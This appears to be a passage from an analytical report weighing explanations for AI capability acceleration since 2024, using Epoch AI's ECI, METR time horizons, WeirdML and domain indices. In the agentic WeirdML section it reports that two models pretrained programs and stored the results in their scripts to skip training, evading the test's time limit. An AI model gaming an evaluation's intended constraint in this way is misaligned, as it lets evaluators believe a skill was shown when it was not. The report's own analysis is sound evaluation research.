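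Splitting models into reasoning and non-reasoning gave the best predictions on the ECI, the time horizon and the mathematics index. Reasoning models started with a jump in scores and then improved two to three times as fast as non-reasoning models. This ratio can be compared across measures because it doesn't depend on the size of each scale's unit. The mathematics result fits the training explanation well but the self-improvement explanation poorly. The four measures are not independent, because WeirdML is one of the benchmarks used to calculate the ECI.

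Several curves that keep steepening did nearly as well, so Epoch AI declines to name a precise growth rate. The choice of curve matters because two straight lines mean that progress sped up once and then held steady, as expected after a change of training method, while a curve that keeps steepening is closer to what self-improvement should produce. Epoch AI updated the ECI analysis with data up to September 2026 and found that scores rose 14 points a year for reasoning models and 6 for other models. In its data, the record score rose from 136.6 in September 2024 to 150.0 in August 2025 and 162.5 in June 2026. The record rose about 15 points a year in both periods, so the pace of the public ECI record did not change again up to June 2026.

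The two lines do not show that reinforcement learning caused the change. In the same few months, companies also began to use more computing power for each answer, and models began to write out their reasoning. The update counts every model up to February 2025 as non-reasoning, except seven that Epoch AI names, and every later model as reasoning. The comparison is therefore mostly between older and newer models, and anything else that changed at about that time could produce the same two lines.

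Epoch AI also cautions that harder-to-verify work may not have sped up as much. The three measures that did speed up consist largely of programming and mathematics, which companies chose to improve and which a computer can check.

### WeirdML, the exception

On the fourth measure, WeirdML, a single straight line predicted best. This is surprising on either view, because WeirdML tests a skill close to AI research and a computer does all the marking. In one of its 17 tasks, the model gets 1,000 sets of 512 points and writes a program that learns which of five shapes each set contains. In another, the program puts shuffled pieces of an image back in order. The model submits a complete script, which has 120 seconds to train and make its predictions on one graphics processor. The model then receives the accuracy and any error messages, and can revise the script four times. The best of the five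 submissions counts.

Epoch AI suggests that WeirdML's limits are the reason. A model gets only five attempts and no outside tools, and recent reinforcement learning has not concentrated on such conditions. This is plausible, but it changes the prediction. For a domain to speed up, its answers would have to be quick to check and companies would also have to train models on something similar. Without knowing what companies trained on, one could explain almost any domain's failure to speed up this way afterwards.

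Epoch AI's other explanation is that the record from before reasoning models is short. Its prediction test for WeirdML also started in January 2025, after OpenAI had released o1, so predicting the initial jump could not improve a curve's score.

The first version of the benchmark, which had six tasks, gives mixed evidence of that jump. In WeirdML's archived results, o1-preview averaged 48.8%, below the 50.9% of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which was not a reasoning model. But o1-preview scored higher on five of the six tasks, though only barely on one of them. On the sixth, in which models learn to recognise digits from 26 labelled examples, it scored 36% and Claude scored 80%. Without that task, o1-preview would have led by about six points. GPT-4o, OpenAI's non-reasoning model of the time, averaged only 36%. With so few tasks, and only five runs for o1-preview on each, the results could be read as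 evidence for or against the jump.

*WeirdML Time Horizons*, which has later results up to February 2026, converts scores on the WeirdML benchmark into the time a typical AI researcher would need to match them. That time rises from 24 minutes for GPT-4 to 38 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, doubling about every 4.8 months (95% interval 3.8 to 5.8). The benchmark's creator sees no change of pace in spring 2024, but has only a couple of models from before then.

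The pace looks less even if one splits the same figures at the first reasoning model:

| Period | From | To | Doubling time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| June 2023 to June 2024 | GPT-4, 24 minutes | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 1.9 hours | About 5.4 months |
| June to September 2024 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 1.9 hours | o1-preview, 6.2 hours | About 1.6 months |
| September 2024 to February 2026 | o1-preview, 6.2 hours | Claude Opus 4.6, 37.7 hours | About 6.5 months |

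On these figures, progress on WeirdML jumped but did not then continue at a faster pace, as it did elsewhere. But each row is based on only two models, and the confidence interval for Claude 3.5 Sonnet runs from one hour to three and a half hours.

The human times are a further weakness because they are estimates from four language models, which sometimes differed by more than a factor of ten. The creator's own estimates for three tasks were three to eight times shorter. Adjusting for them lengthens the doubling time to 5.7 months, which suggests that the trend is more reliable than the horizon lengths themselves. The horizons also depend on the kind of difficulty. GPT-5's horizon was shorter with a high pass mark than with a low one. The creator suspects that models gain most on tasks that need a lot of routine code, and less on tasks that need a clever idea and little code.

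A newer experiment, the agentic variant of WeirdML, is directly relevant to Epoch AI's explanation. The model can explore the training data, write and run its own trial programs on a graphics processor, and use up to 20 million tokens (word fragments) on each task. The 17 tasks, the hidden answers and the limit of five scored submissions are unchanged.

| Model | Standard WeirdML | With tools and free exploration |
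| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.4% | 87.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 84.9% | 88.3% |

The average of the best scores that any model has reached on each task is 92.3%. Tools closed about 70% of the gap to that average for Opus 4.7 and nearly half of it for GPT-5.5. Tools seldom produced a new record on an individual task, but with them the models came close to the record much more reliably.

Some of the gain may come from evading the time limit. When the models could submit a file, both found they could train a program in advance, store the result as text inside the script and skip training at marking time. Opus 4.7 did this on five tasks and GPT-5.5 on four. The rules allow this, and it rarely beat the best known score, but it illustrates that a check rewards any solution that passes, even if the designer meant to test a different skill.

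The experiment supports the claim that the standard rules hold models back. It can't show that progress with tools sped up, because it covers only two models, both from April 2026, and older models might have gained just as much from the same tools. Running GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet under the new rules would test whether the gain has grown.

### Whether the 2024 speed-up came too early for self-improvement

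An earlier analysis by Epoch AI estimated that progress on the ECI sped up by 90% in April 2024, from about 8 points a year to 15, though Epoch AI warns that scores from before 2023 are very uncertain. It also estimated that growth in METR's time horizons sped up by 40% in October 2024. That is well short of the doubling or tripling in the later study, so the estimated size of the acceleration depends heavily on the data and the curve used.

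Matheus Popst, in a comment on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for AI safety research, argues that this was at least 18 months before AI coding tools helped researchers. Based on anecdotes, he doubts that AI sped up the work of any researcher at an AI company before Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5-Codex came out in autumn 2025. That may be too strict, since programmers already used AI to complete lines of code in 2024, but a small benefit would not be enough. In the invented example of the last section, software research had to run 2.8 times as fast to raise the total pace by 90%. The leading models of early 2024 could hardly have sped it up that much, as METR put GPT-4's horizon at four minutes.

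April 2024 is also too early for reasoning models, since OpenAI did not release o1-preview until September. Part of the mismatch may come from the fitting method, because a curve that can bend but not jump has to bend before the jump to reach the higher scores in time. In Epoch AI's current figures, the line for reasoning models starts 4.7 points above the line for other models in September 2024. The two lines meet in February 2024 if extended backwards, so a jump in September would produce a fitted bend in roughly the spring.

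Progress in non-reasoning models seems to have sped up as well. The best score among them rose about 3 points a year from March 2023 to June 2024, and about 11 a year from then to February 2025. GPT-4's score is uncertain by about five points either way, so the true difference between these rates could be much smaller. If the speed-up is real, something besides visible reasoning helped, such as reinforcement learning in non-reasoning models, better training data or larger models.

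Popst also suspects that the acceleration is temporary, because companies are scaling up methods from a very low base and further scaling will take much more computing power. Suppose a company spends 100 units of computing power on training, one of them on reinforcement learning. Multiplying that one unit by 50 would raise the total to 149, but doing so again would raise it to about 2,600. Progress should slow when companies can no longer scale up reinforcement learning with such small increases in the total, though growth in the ECI had not slowed by June 2026.

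The early date is good evidence that AI helping its own developers did not cause the 2024 speed-up. It is much weaker evidence about later speed-ups, which could have a different cause. Infobae reports that METR attributes about 80% of the recent speed-up at Anthropic to the use of AI, with great uncertainty, and is confident that faster growth in computing power did not cause it. But METR's estimate depends on an index of easily checked tasks, which may overstate the wider improvement. The causes could also overlap. If an AI company's current model writes the practice problems and tests for its next one, AI is speeding up its own development partly through more reinforcement learning.

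## The view that the lead follows money and computing power

Coding may lead simply because companies spend more on improving it. More training compute, the amount of calculation that goes into training a model, should improve most domains at about the same time, because a larger training run usually makes a model better at chemistry as well as at code. Targeted spending, on practice tasks and the staff to design them, should improve only the domains that a company chooses. If a company's product earns money from one kind of work, the company has a reason to spend more on that work. Companies have different priorities, so their models should end up with different strengths.

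### A general surge in computing power

Under the conversion Cunningham and colleagues use, each tripling of compute adds about 7 points to the ECI. If compute triples at regular intervals, the ECI rises at a constant rate, so growth in compute can explain an acceleration only if the triplings come faster.

There is little sign that computing power began to grow faster when the ECI did, in September 2024. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, training compute for frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020 (90% interval four- to sixfold), and that trend held steady through September 2024. Growth in the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter slowed from about sixfold in 2023 to about 2.5-fold a year since 2024.

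By the same conversion, fivefold annual growth in training compute should add about 10 points a year, but non-reasoning models gained only 6. Part of the gap is because the best models were not always those trained with the most compute. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) notes that most of the leading models in the two and a half years after GPT-4 used less than three times its compute. Fivefold annual growth would have brought them to about 56 times GPT-4's compute by the end of that period.

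GPT-5 is the clearest case. OpenAI released it in August 2025, six months after GPT-4.5, and very likely used less compute to train it. But Epoch AI scores GPT-5 at 150.0 on the ECI and GPT-4.5 at 137.6. A gain that large from compute alone would have taken nearly seven times as much compute.

OpenAI changed how it divided its compute between pretraining and post-training. Pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text, used to take about 100 times as much compute as post-training, which covers all later training, including reinforcement learning. With the methods behind reasoning models, tripling post-training became at least as useful as tripling pretraining, and far cheaper. On Epoch AI's illustrative budget of $200 million for pretraining and $2 million for post-training, tripling pretraining costs another $400 million and tripling post-training another $4 million. Epoch AI thinks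 OpenAI was in a hurry, partly because Anthropic's models had been better at coding, and didn't have time to work out how to apply the new methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5. Epoch AI expected later GPT models to go back to larger runs, since post-training can't grow so cheaply for long.

Compute may still have mattered indirectly, because companies also use it for experiments that help researchers find better training methods. Epoch AI found that final training runs used a minority of research compute at all three companies it examined. OpenAI's spending on research compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025. But OpenAI's total compute did not grow in a sudden burst either, since Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that it quadrupled in 2024 and again in 2025.

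A very large training run does not guarantee a better model. Grok 4, from Elon Musk's xAI, had the largest training run that Epoch AI knows of, at about 5 × 10²⁶ calculations. It scores 146.9 on the ECI, about three points below GPT-5, which came out a month later. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that some observers suspect Grok 4 lacked improvements in training methods that other companies had already made.

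Companies with more compute do tend to have better models overall:

| Developer | Compute at end of 2025, in equivalents of Nvidia's H100 chip | Best public model by end of April 2026 | ECI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | GPT-5.5 Pro | 161.7 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 154.6 |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | Claude Opus 4.7 | 155.9 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | Muse Spark | 152.6 |
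| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.62 million | Grok 4.20 | 152.1 |

The compute figures have wide error ranges and include chips used to serve customers. Even so, OpenAI has nearly three times SpaceXAI's compute and leads it by almost 10 points, not far from the 7 points that tripling compute should add. General ability may well depend on compute, but leadership in coding evidently depends on something else too, since Anthropic built its coding lead with about two-thirds of OpenAI's compute.

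A general surge in compute might also explain single jumps in capabilities. The writer Benjamin Todd suggests in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that Anthropic may have increased training compute unusually sharply for Claude Mythos. The model's price is about five times higher, which suggests that it is about five times larger. Such a step would bring later gains forward without permanently speeding up progress. However, METR's assessment of Anthropic rules out faster growth in compute as the cause of the company's speed-up.

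Todd also reports that Mythos looked like six months of progress in two months on Anthropic's index, but roughly on trend on Epoch AI's. He guesses that Anthropic's index contains more coding tasks, which would mean that the jump was mostly in coding and that a general surge would not explain it. But a commenter on his essay points out that the Epoch AI estimate was converted from Anthropic's figures, so the difference is not evidence that coding jumped further than other skills.

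### What a company can buy

Companies can spend money to improve a model in one domain by buying or building reinforcement learning environments, which are simulated workspaces with tasks and automatic checks. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* notes that developers are investing heavily in specialised data of this kind, including environments for particular industries. If training on such tasks generalised well, companies would have less reason to buy them industry by industry. The purchases are only suggestive evidence of poor generalisation, because a company might buy varied tasks to improve general ability.

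Revenue can then widen an early lead. Todd estimates that the combined revenue of the leading developers, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025. Anthropic's grew about tenfold a year and OpenAI's three- to fourfold. A company whose coding tool sells well can afford more chips and coding tasks to improve it, and the better tool attracts more customers. This feedback loop would improve coding models even if AI contributed nothing to research.

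### How Epoch AI scores a model by domain

Targeted spending should give each developer's models a distinctive profile of strengths. Epoch AI's separate indices for software engineering and mathematics make such profiles visible. *Domain-specific ECI* explains that Epoch AI takes each benchmark's difficulty and slope from the general index, holds them fixed, and finds the ability that best fits a model's scores in one domain. The method requires scores on at least two benchmarks in that domain.

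Suppose a model has a general ECI of 155, and two coding benchmarks have difficulties of 150 and 160, each with a slope of 0.1 per point. The formula predicts scores of 62% and 38%. If the model actually scores 69% and 45%, an ability of 158 fits those scores, so its software index is 3 points above its general one. In this invented example, the 3-point gap corresponds to about seven percentage points on each benchmark.

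Epoch AI scales these indices to match the ECI, so they can't show whether coding has improved faster than mathematics. They also measure each model against other models. If every company doubled its spending on coding at the same time, coding benchmarks would look easier and no model would stand out. The indices can therefore show a difference in priorities between companies, but not a priority that all of them share.

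The scale fixes Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150 in every domain, so their scores can't show a strength or weakness in any one domain. If Claude 3.5 Sonnet was really 2 points better at coding than its general score suggests, the coding scale would be stretched by a ninth. A later model with a general score of 160 and no special strength in coding would then appear about a point better at coding than it is.

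### Claude's strength in coding

Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (May 2026) found the pattern that targeted spending should produce. Most generations of Claude, including the recent models, have a software index above their general index. Their mathematics index is below the general one, but the gap has narrowed to within one point for Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7.

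OpenAI's latest model has nearly the opposite profile. In September 2026 Epoch AI's Alexander Barry and Jaeho Lee reported these scores:

| Model | General | Software engineering | Mathematics |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-6 Astra | 166 | 164 | 170 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 164 | 167 | Not given |

At the recent pace of 14 points a year, Claude's 3-point surplus in coding equals about two and a half months of progress, and Astra's 4-point surplus in mathematics equals about three and a half. When Epoch AI launched the index, 5 points corresponded to roughly a doubling of METR's time horizon, so 3 points would make the horizon about 50% longer. These differences are modest, and the 90% interval for a leading model's general score extends about 3 points either way. One model's surplus could therefore easily be noise, but noise is a much less likely explanation for the same surplus in most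 generations of Claude.

The ranking in coding also depends on which test is used. OpenAI calls Astra the best model for software engineering to date, and Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that benchmarks AI models, ranks it first on Terminal-Bench 4.0, which tests work at a computer's command line.

A separate analysis by Epoch AI found Claude's profile without first sorting benchmarks into domains. It used principal component analysis, which looks for the weighted mixes of benchmark scores that account for most of the variation between models. The largest mix is general ability. After removing it, Epoch AI found a smaller mix that its researcher described as being good at agentic tasks but bad at vision and perhaps at mathematics. The five models that score highest on this mix are all Claude models, and the five lowest are all from OpenAI.

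This second mix is only borderline significant. Its largest positive weights are on tests of office work in a simulated company and of operating a desktop computer, and none of the seven benchmarks with the largest weights is a dedicated coding benchmark. Anthropic's focus on coding agents could still explain the mix, since these agents need to work through many steps and use tools, but so could other causes, such as a lack of effort on video.

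Two of the five most Claude-like models came out in June and October 2024, before coding agents were practical. Anthropic's models therefore had their distinctive strengths before AI could have done much of the company's research, so company priorities explain those early strengths better than self-improvement does.

The narrowing gap in mathematics is harder to interpret. Anthropic may have spent more on mathematics, or its newer training methods may suit mathematics as well as code. The general index itself may also have changed. Todd's best guess is that mathematics contributes much of the progress at the top of Epoch AI's index. If so, a leading model's general and mathematics scores would tend to converge, though Astra's 4-point gap shows that they don't have to.

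### Why a bought lead looks like self-improvement

Anthropic and OpenAI both say they aim to automate AI research, so either may be paying for a lead in coding to start a feedback loop in which AI speeds up AI research. The same lead would appear if the loop never started, or if the company only wanted to sell a coding tool.

Acceleration after the spending doesn't settle the question either. METR (2026) notes that crediting progress to AI's contribution to research also requires estimating how much human researchers and training compute contributed. It adds that such evidence always comes late, because the gains can't be measured until they appear in a finished model.

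The most useful comparison would be between companies that spend about the same on coding but differ in how much AI helps their researchers. Suppose two companies have equal compute and buy equally many coding tasks, but one has had a much stronger unreleased model for six months. If spending determines the lead, their next models should improve at coding by about the same amount. If AI help matters, the company with the stronger model should improve more at coding, and later in domains where neither company spent extra. It would also be useful to compare two companies that get the same help from AI when only one spends heavily on coding, because any difference in their coding scores would measure the effect of that spending.

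Epoch AI's domain indices would suit this comparison, because they score two companies' models on the same scale within each domain. But the comparison needs each company's budget by domain, and Epoch AI's compute estimates combine research, training and serving customers without dividing the total by domain. Companies can also use each other's public coding agents, so the help they get from AI differs only through their unreleased models.

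Until such budgets are public, the best available check is whether Claude's advantage in coding grew after 2025. Epoch AI describes the advantage as consistent across most generations, which a steady emphasis on coding would produce. A loop that operated only at Anthropic and improved only coding would have widened it. But if rivals ran similar loops, or if the gains spread to every domain, the advantage could have stayed the same while all the companies accelerated.

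## The view that all capabilities rise together

The differences between companies' models are small compared with what the models have in common. Claude's lead in coding equals a few months of general progress, and a model that beats another at coding usually beats it at chemistry too. If what the models share is a general ability, a speed-up would reach coding, science and office work at about the same time, though models would still score lower in some domains because some tasks are harder for every model.

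### One number behind many benchmarks

Epoch AI compared how 17 benchmarks rank the models tested on them. The rank correlation between two benchmarks is 1 if they put the models in the same order and 0 if the two orders are unrelated. The median across pairs was 0.73. It was 0.79 for pairs of the same kind, such as two coding tests, and 0.68 for pairs of different kinds. A model's rank on a coding benchmark therefore predicts its rank on a reasoning benchmark nearly as well as its rank on another coding benchmark.

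The single ability score behind the ECI also fits the data well. Ho and colleagues compared the benchmark scores it implies with the actual ones and found an average R² of 0.71 on benchmarks with more than 25 results and 0.81 on those with more than 40. These figures are a little optimistic because the same scores were used in the fit. Ho and colleagues chose a single number for simplicity and acknowledge that it can't capture everything a model can do.

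The principal component analysis that identified Claude's profile also supports this view. In Epoch AI's data, the first component accounts for about half of the variation between models, and every benchmark has a positive weight in it. The second component, which matches Claude's profile, explains barely more variation than one would find in random data.

Other analyses find a stronger general factor. In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026), which used 19 models and five tests of knowledge, mathematics and coding, the largest component accounted for 90% of the variation and the second for 6.6%. In *One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026), the largest accounted for 79% across 96 model configurations and twelve benchmarks. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) found that one factor accounted for 75% of the variation among 156 models on ten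 benchmarks. The share depends on which tests are included, and Epoch AI's figure is the lowest, probably because its tests included games, video and operating a desktop computer.

Four of Zhu's twelve benchmarks are meant to resemble paid work. If office work were a separate ability, these four should have formed their own factor, but under the rule Zhu had fixed in advance, they did not. When Zhu predicted a model's score on one of the four from its scores on the other eleven benchmarks, three factors explained 81% of the variation, compared with 77% for a simple average. Using three factors helped about as much on the other eight benchmarks, and the gain disappeared with tree-based prediction methods, which fitted the data less well.

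### A shared factor without a shared pace

None of these results shows that domains improve at the same pace. In the invented figures used earlier to define timing, coding sped up two years before science, yet the correlation between the two columns is 0.99 and a single component accounts for over 99% of their variation. These statistics are high mainly because the two scores both rise every year. Krakauer and Zhu also rescale every benchmark to the same average and spread before the analysis, which removes any difference in how far the scores rose.

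Much of the general factor may reflect the passage of time. Epoch AI notes that models released years apart will rank the same way on almost any benchmark. Zhu tried to remove this effect by subtracting the release-date trend from each benchmark's scores. The first factor's share of the benchmarks' shared variation fell from 74.5% to 59.6%, though the interval for the fall runs from −5 to 33 points. A model that is good for its date on one test still tends to be good for its date on the others, which is better evidence for a general ability than the raw correlations.

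Even if a general factor is real, it has two possible explanations, which Epoch AI calls the "deep" and "contingent" worlds. In the deep world, one underlying ability governs performance on unrelated tasks, so developers can only raise everything at once. In the contingent world, the abilities are separate, and developers raise them together because customers want them all and developers can afford the work. Psychologists have had the same argument about human intelligence for a century. Charles Spearman proposed a single general ability in 1904, and Godfrey Thomson replied in 1916 that tests would also correlate if each drew on an overlapping sample of many small abilities.

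Benchmark scores look much the same in the deep world and the contingent world. In the deep world, any speed-up has to be general. In the contingent world, the domains stay together only as long as developers keep spending on all of them, so a company that concentrated on AI research could pull research skills ahead. Epoch AI takes Claude's uneven profile as a little evidence for the contingent world.

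Krakauer found signs that the common factor has weakened. On four benchmarks, the first component accounted for 92% of the variation among models released between March 2023 and March 2024, 80% among those released in the next six months, and 64% among those released from September 2024 onwards. In the last group, the second component seemed to separate long chains of reasoning from breadth of knowledge, as one would expect if reinforcement learning had improved some skills more than others. But that group contains only four models, which allows at most three components, so the first would account for at least a third of the variation even if the tests had nothing in common. Krakauer says the sample is too small to confirm a second factor.

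### METR's comparison of domains in 2025

To compare pace, one has to put the domains on a common scale without forcing them to match. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) was the first broad attempt. Its original time horizons covered only software and research tasks, so METR added nine existing benchmarks and, by a different method, road data on Tesla's self-driving software. It ran almost no new tests. It took published scores and estimated how long the tasks would take a person:

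| Test | Kind of work | Source of the human times |
| --- | --- | --- |
| SWE-bench Verified | Repairing software | Annotators' estimates for an engineer who knows the code |
| LiveCodeBench | Competitive programming | Rule of thumb: 8, 20 or 40 minutes by difficulty |
| MATH | Contest mathematics | One researcher timed himself on 28 problems |
| Mock AIME | Harder contest mathematics | Time a contestant should allot to each question |
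| GPQA Diamond | Doctoral-level science questions | Average of two experts' estimates |
| OSWorld | Operating a desktop computer | Length of recorded demonstrations |
| WebArena | Using websites | Recordings of people doing the tasks |
| Video-MME | Questions about videos | Length of the video |
| RLBench | Simulated robot arm | Length of recorded demonstrations |
| Tesla | Driving | Distance between interventions, converted to time |

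METR then fitted its usual curve, with an allowance for lucky guesses on multiple-choice tests. Coding, contest mathematics and science questions all had 50% horizons of roughly 50 to 200 minutes, which doubled every two to six months. METR's own software tasks were in the middle of the group, with a horizon of about 100 minutes that doubled every four months. The horizon for computer use was around two minutes in March 2025, about 50 times shorter, but it was growing at a similar rate about two years behind. That lag is consistent with the gap, since two years of four-month doublings is a factor of 64. The horizon for Tesla's software took about 20 months to double. No domain showed slowing growth.

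This is the best evidence against an early lead for research skills. AI was far better at software than at computer use, but it was not improving faster at software than at contest mathematics. The two-year lag also gives a testable prediction. If computer use kept doubling every four months from two minutes, it would reach 100 minutes in early 2027.

"Similar" covers a wide range, however. A horizon that doubles every two months grows 64-fold in a year, and one that doubles every six months grows fourfold. If two domains differed that much, one would be improving much faster than the other, but METR's data are too rough to tell whether they do.

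One weakness of METR's estimates is that some benchmarks report only an overall score, which doesn't show how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. For these, METR assumed the average slope from its software tasks. Suppose every task on a test takes a person ten minutes and a model's score rises from 70% to 90%. With METR's assumed slope, the model's time horizon rises from 27 minutes to about 127. With a slope twice as steep, it rises from 16 minutes to 36. On LiveCodeBench, METR found that the assumed slope produced faster growth than the full data did.

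METR also dropped video questions from the main comparison, because a video's length hardly affected how hard the questions were. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro correctly answered 82% of questions on videos under two minutes and 67% on videos of 30 to 60 minutes, so a time horizon extrapolated from those scores would be many hours long and mean little.

Few models had scores on every test, and some leaderboards left out the best models. Only OSWorld and WebArena had short horizons, so METR could not say whether weak domains generally catch up. METR also suspects that people build benchmarks where they expect progress soon, which would leave out domains that are not improving. All of these tests except driving are easy to check, so the training-method view also predicts that performance on them would rise at a common pace.

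The data end in mid-2025, before the suspected speed-up of that autumn. Nobody appears to have repeated the comparison with 2026 models. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, which is kept up to date, still reports similar exponential trends in other domains at different levels, and states that horizons across all economically valuable tasks will probably differ by several orders of magnitude. Coding could have pulled ahead since mid-2025 even if the domains improved at the same pace until then.

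### Scales without a natural unit

Comparisons of pace also assume that a step on the scale means the same amount of progress everywhere. Ability, unlike temperature, has no unit that guarantees this. The gap between IQ scores of 85 and 100 equals the gap between 130 and 145 only because psychologists constructed the scale that way. The ECI's steps similarly depend on its assumed S-shaped curve, which makes a rise from 27% to 50% on a test equal to a rise from 50% to 73%. Another curve that fitted the scores about as well would give different steps.

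Time horizons are measured in minutes of human work, which have a real zero and a real unit but are not units of ability. METR estimated a time horizon of 293 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 and 719 for Opus 4.6. In minutes, that increase was larger than all previous AI progress, but it was about 1.3 doublings, compared with more than six between GPT-4 and Opus 4.5. We can't tell from the data which count is right, because difficulty may grow with the logarithm of the time a task takes. The order of models within a domain and the date of a sharp bend in progress are the same on any scale.

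The ECI and METR's time horizons both began rising faster in 2024, and Epoch AI treats them as separate measures of that acceleration. But both switched from easier to harder tests at about the time reasoning models arrived. That shared flaw could have produced both accelerations, in which case their date would be misleading.

The flaw in METR's scale would be that it combines two kinds of task. About the easiest quarter of the collection consists of very short actions, and most of the rest are longer projects that require many steps in a row. If a model's success rate per step rises from 90% to 95%, its score rises by 5 points on a one-step task but from 12% to 36% on a 20-step task. Steady progress would therefore look faster once models had mastered the short tasks. Each model gets a single slope for the whole collection, so the fit can't separate the two kinds. Progress in the raw score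 does speed up at about the point where models have mastered the short tasks.

The ECI gives every benchmark its own slope, so the problem there would be a change in what the index measures. Many benchmarks released since 2024 test mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning, the skills that reasoning models are best at. They also separate strong models from weak ones about 1.5 times as sharply as older benchmarks do. If the tests shifted towards the models' new strengths, a speed-up in those skills would look like a speed-up in general ability. WeirdML, a single unchanged test, showed a jump but no lasting change of pace, which fits this explanation without proving it. A proper test would be to run the leading models of each year since 2022 on one fixed set of tasks with a wide range of difficulty.

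Twelve benchmarks carry 80% of the weight in Epoch AI's general component, and at least seven of them test programming or mathematics. An acceleration confined to those two fields would raise such an index and look like a general acceleration. The domain versions of the ECI can't be used to detect this, because Epoch AI rescales each one to the general index.

### Four abilities instead of one

A single index of capability cannot account for the scores of both people and AI models, because they find different tests hard. Highly skilled people outside their own field score 22% on GPQA Diamond, where guessing would give 25%, but graduates in science and engineering score 98% on the abstract puzzles of the ARC-AGI benchmark. Many models do the opposite, scoring higher on GPQA Diamond than on ARC-AGI.

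In August 2026 a group of researchers rebuilt the index with four abilities, and included groups of people as test-takers alongside the models. The expected score on a benchmark is

score = *g* + (1 − *g*)σ(*a*₁θ₁ + *a*₂θ₂ + *a*₃θ₃ + *a*₄θ₄ − *d*)

where *g* is the score from guessing, each θ is one of the test-taker's abilities, each *a* is how much the benchmark depends on that ability, and *d* is its difficulty. Because the terms add up, strength in one ability can make up for weakness in another. The researchers also tried a version in which a benchmark requires all four abilities at once, but the fit did not settle on an answer.

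They named the abilities after the benchmarks that depend on them most:

| Ability | Typical tests | Best models against people, August 2026 | Recent trend |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fluid intelligence | Abstract visual puzzles | Around skilled generalists, below experts | No sign of slowing |
| Scientific knowledge and reasoning | Biology and chemistry questions, FrontierMath | Above every human group | No sign of slowing |
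| Agentic capabilities | Long software and freelance tasks | Just reaching skilled generalists | Possibly speeding up |
| Older question answering | Reading and common-sense questions | Unknown, since nobody ran these tests on the newest models | Unknown |

The four abilities predicted held-out scores far better than a single ability did, by about 30 standard errors. Part of that gain would probably disappear if the data covered only models, because people's profile is so unlike the models'.

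The abilities do not seem to improve at the same rate, but their rates are hard to compare because each is measured in its own arbitrary unit. The scores of human groups provide a rough common reference. Models are near the level of skilled generalists on both puzzles and agentic tasks. If recent trends continue, they will pass committees of experts on agentic tasks by mid-2027, but will not pass the top individual performers on puzzles until mid-2028. By that measure, agentic ability is rising faster. But the human scores for agentic tasks come from a handful of measurements, and in four of the ten runs the human groups' scores came out different, which moves the dates by months or years.

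The method also biases the estimates towards steady growth. Only 6% of the pairings of test-takers and benchmarks have results, so the researchers had to add assumptions. One is that each new model in a family improves on the last, and by more if more time has passed. The steady growth in other abilities therefore partly results from this assumption, whereas the speed-up in agentic ability appeared despite it. Even if that speed-up is real, it doesn't show that coding is ahead of other abilities, because the same axis covers software repair and many kinds of paid freelance projects.

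## What benchmarks in coding, mathematics, cybersecurity and science show up to 2026

An index that combines software repair and freelance work on a single scale can't show whether coding is ahead of other fields. Scores on individual benchmarks are a rougher measure, but they show each field separately.

CORE-Bench tests whether a model can reproduce a published paper's results using the paper's code and data. FrontierMath Tier 4 contains the hardest problems in Epoch AI's mathematics benchmark. Humanity's Last Exam consists of very difficult questions written by experts in over 100 fields. ARC-AGI-3 consists of unfamiliar interactive puzzles that people can solve without special knowledge. The cybersecurity figures come from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models.

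| Domain | Measure | Earlier rate | Latest rate or gain | Date of change | Room left on the test |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Software engineering | METR's 50% time horizon | Doubled every 7 months (2019 to 2025) | Doubles every 3.6 months (November 2026) | 2024 | Very little above 16 hours until METR added longer tasks |
| Software engineering | SWE-bench | – | Low single digits to near the maximum in two years | – | None |
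| Machine-learning engineering | Anthropic's training-code task | – | 3-fold to 52-fold speed-up, May 2025 to April 2026 | – | No maximum score |
| Reproducing research | CORE-Bench | – | About 20% to near the maximum in fifteen months | – | None |
| Mathematics | Epoch AI's mathematics index | Pace of non-reasoning models | Two to three times that pace | Late 2024 | Little on the hardest problems |
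| Mathematics | FrontierMath Tier 4 | – | 5% to 97.6%, July 2025 to September 2026 | – | None |
| Cybersecurity | UK institute's task length | Doubled every 8 months | Doubled every 4.7 months, then faster | Unclear | Unclear |
| Science questions | GPQA Diamond | – | 75% to 85%, December 2024 to October 2025 | – | Little |
| Expert questions, all fields | Humanity's Last Exam | – | 5% to 25%, January to October 2025 | – | Plenty in October 2025 |
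| Abstract puzzles | ARC-AGI-3 | – | 0.5% to 62.7%, March to September 2026 | – | Depends on the tools allowed |

A dash marks a test whose scores start too late or cover too few dates to show a change of pace. The table omits Epoch AI's software-engineering index because its scaling hides differences in pace between fields.

### The order by level, rate and timing

Compared with people, models do best on mathematics and science questions. They solve nearly all of FrontierMath's hardest problems, and Bengio and colleagues describe FrontierMath's problems in general, not only the hardest, as taking experts hours or days. Software is harder to rank, because models succeed about half the time at self-contained tasks of 16 hours or more but do much worse on ordinary work. Models do worst on the puzzles, where the best model scores about 63% under standard conditions and people complete all of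 them.

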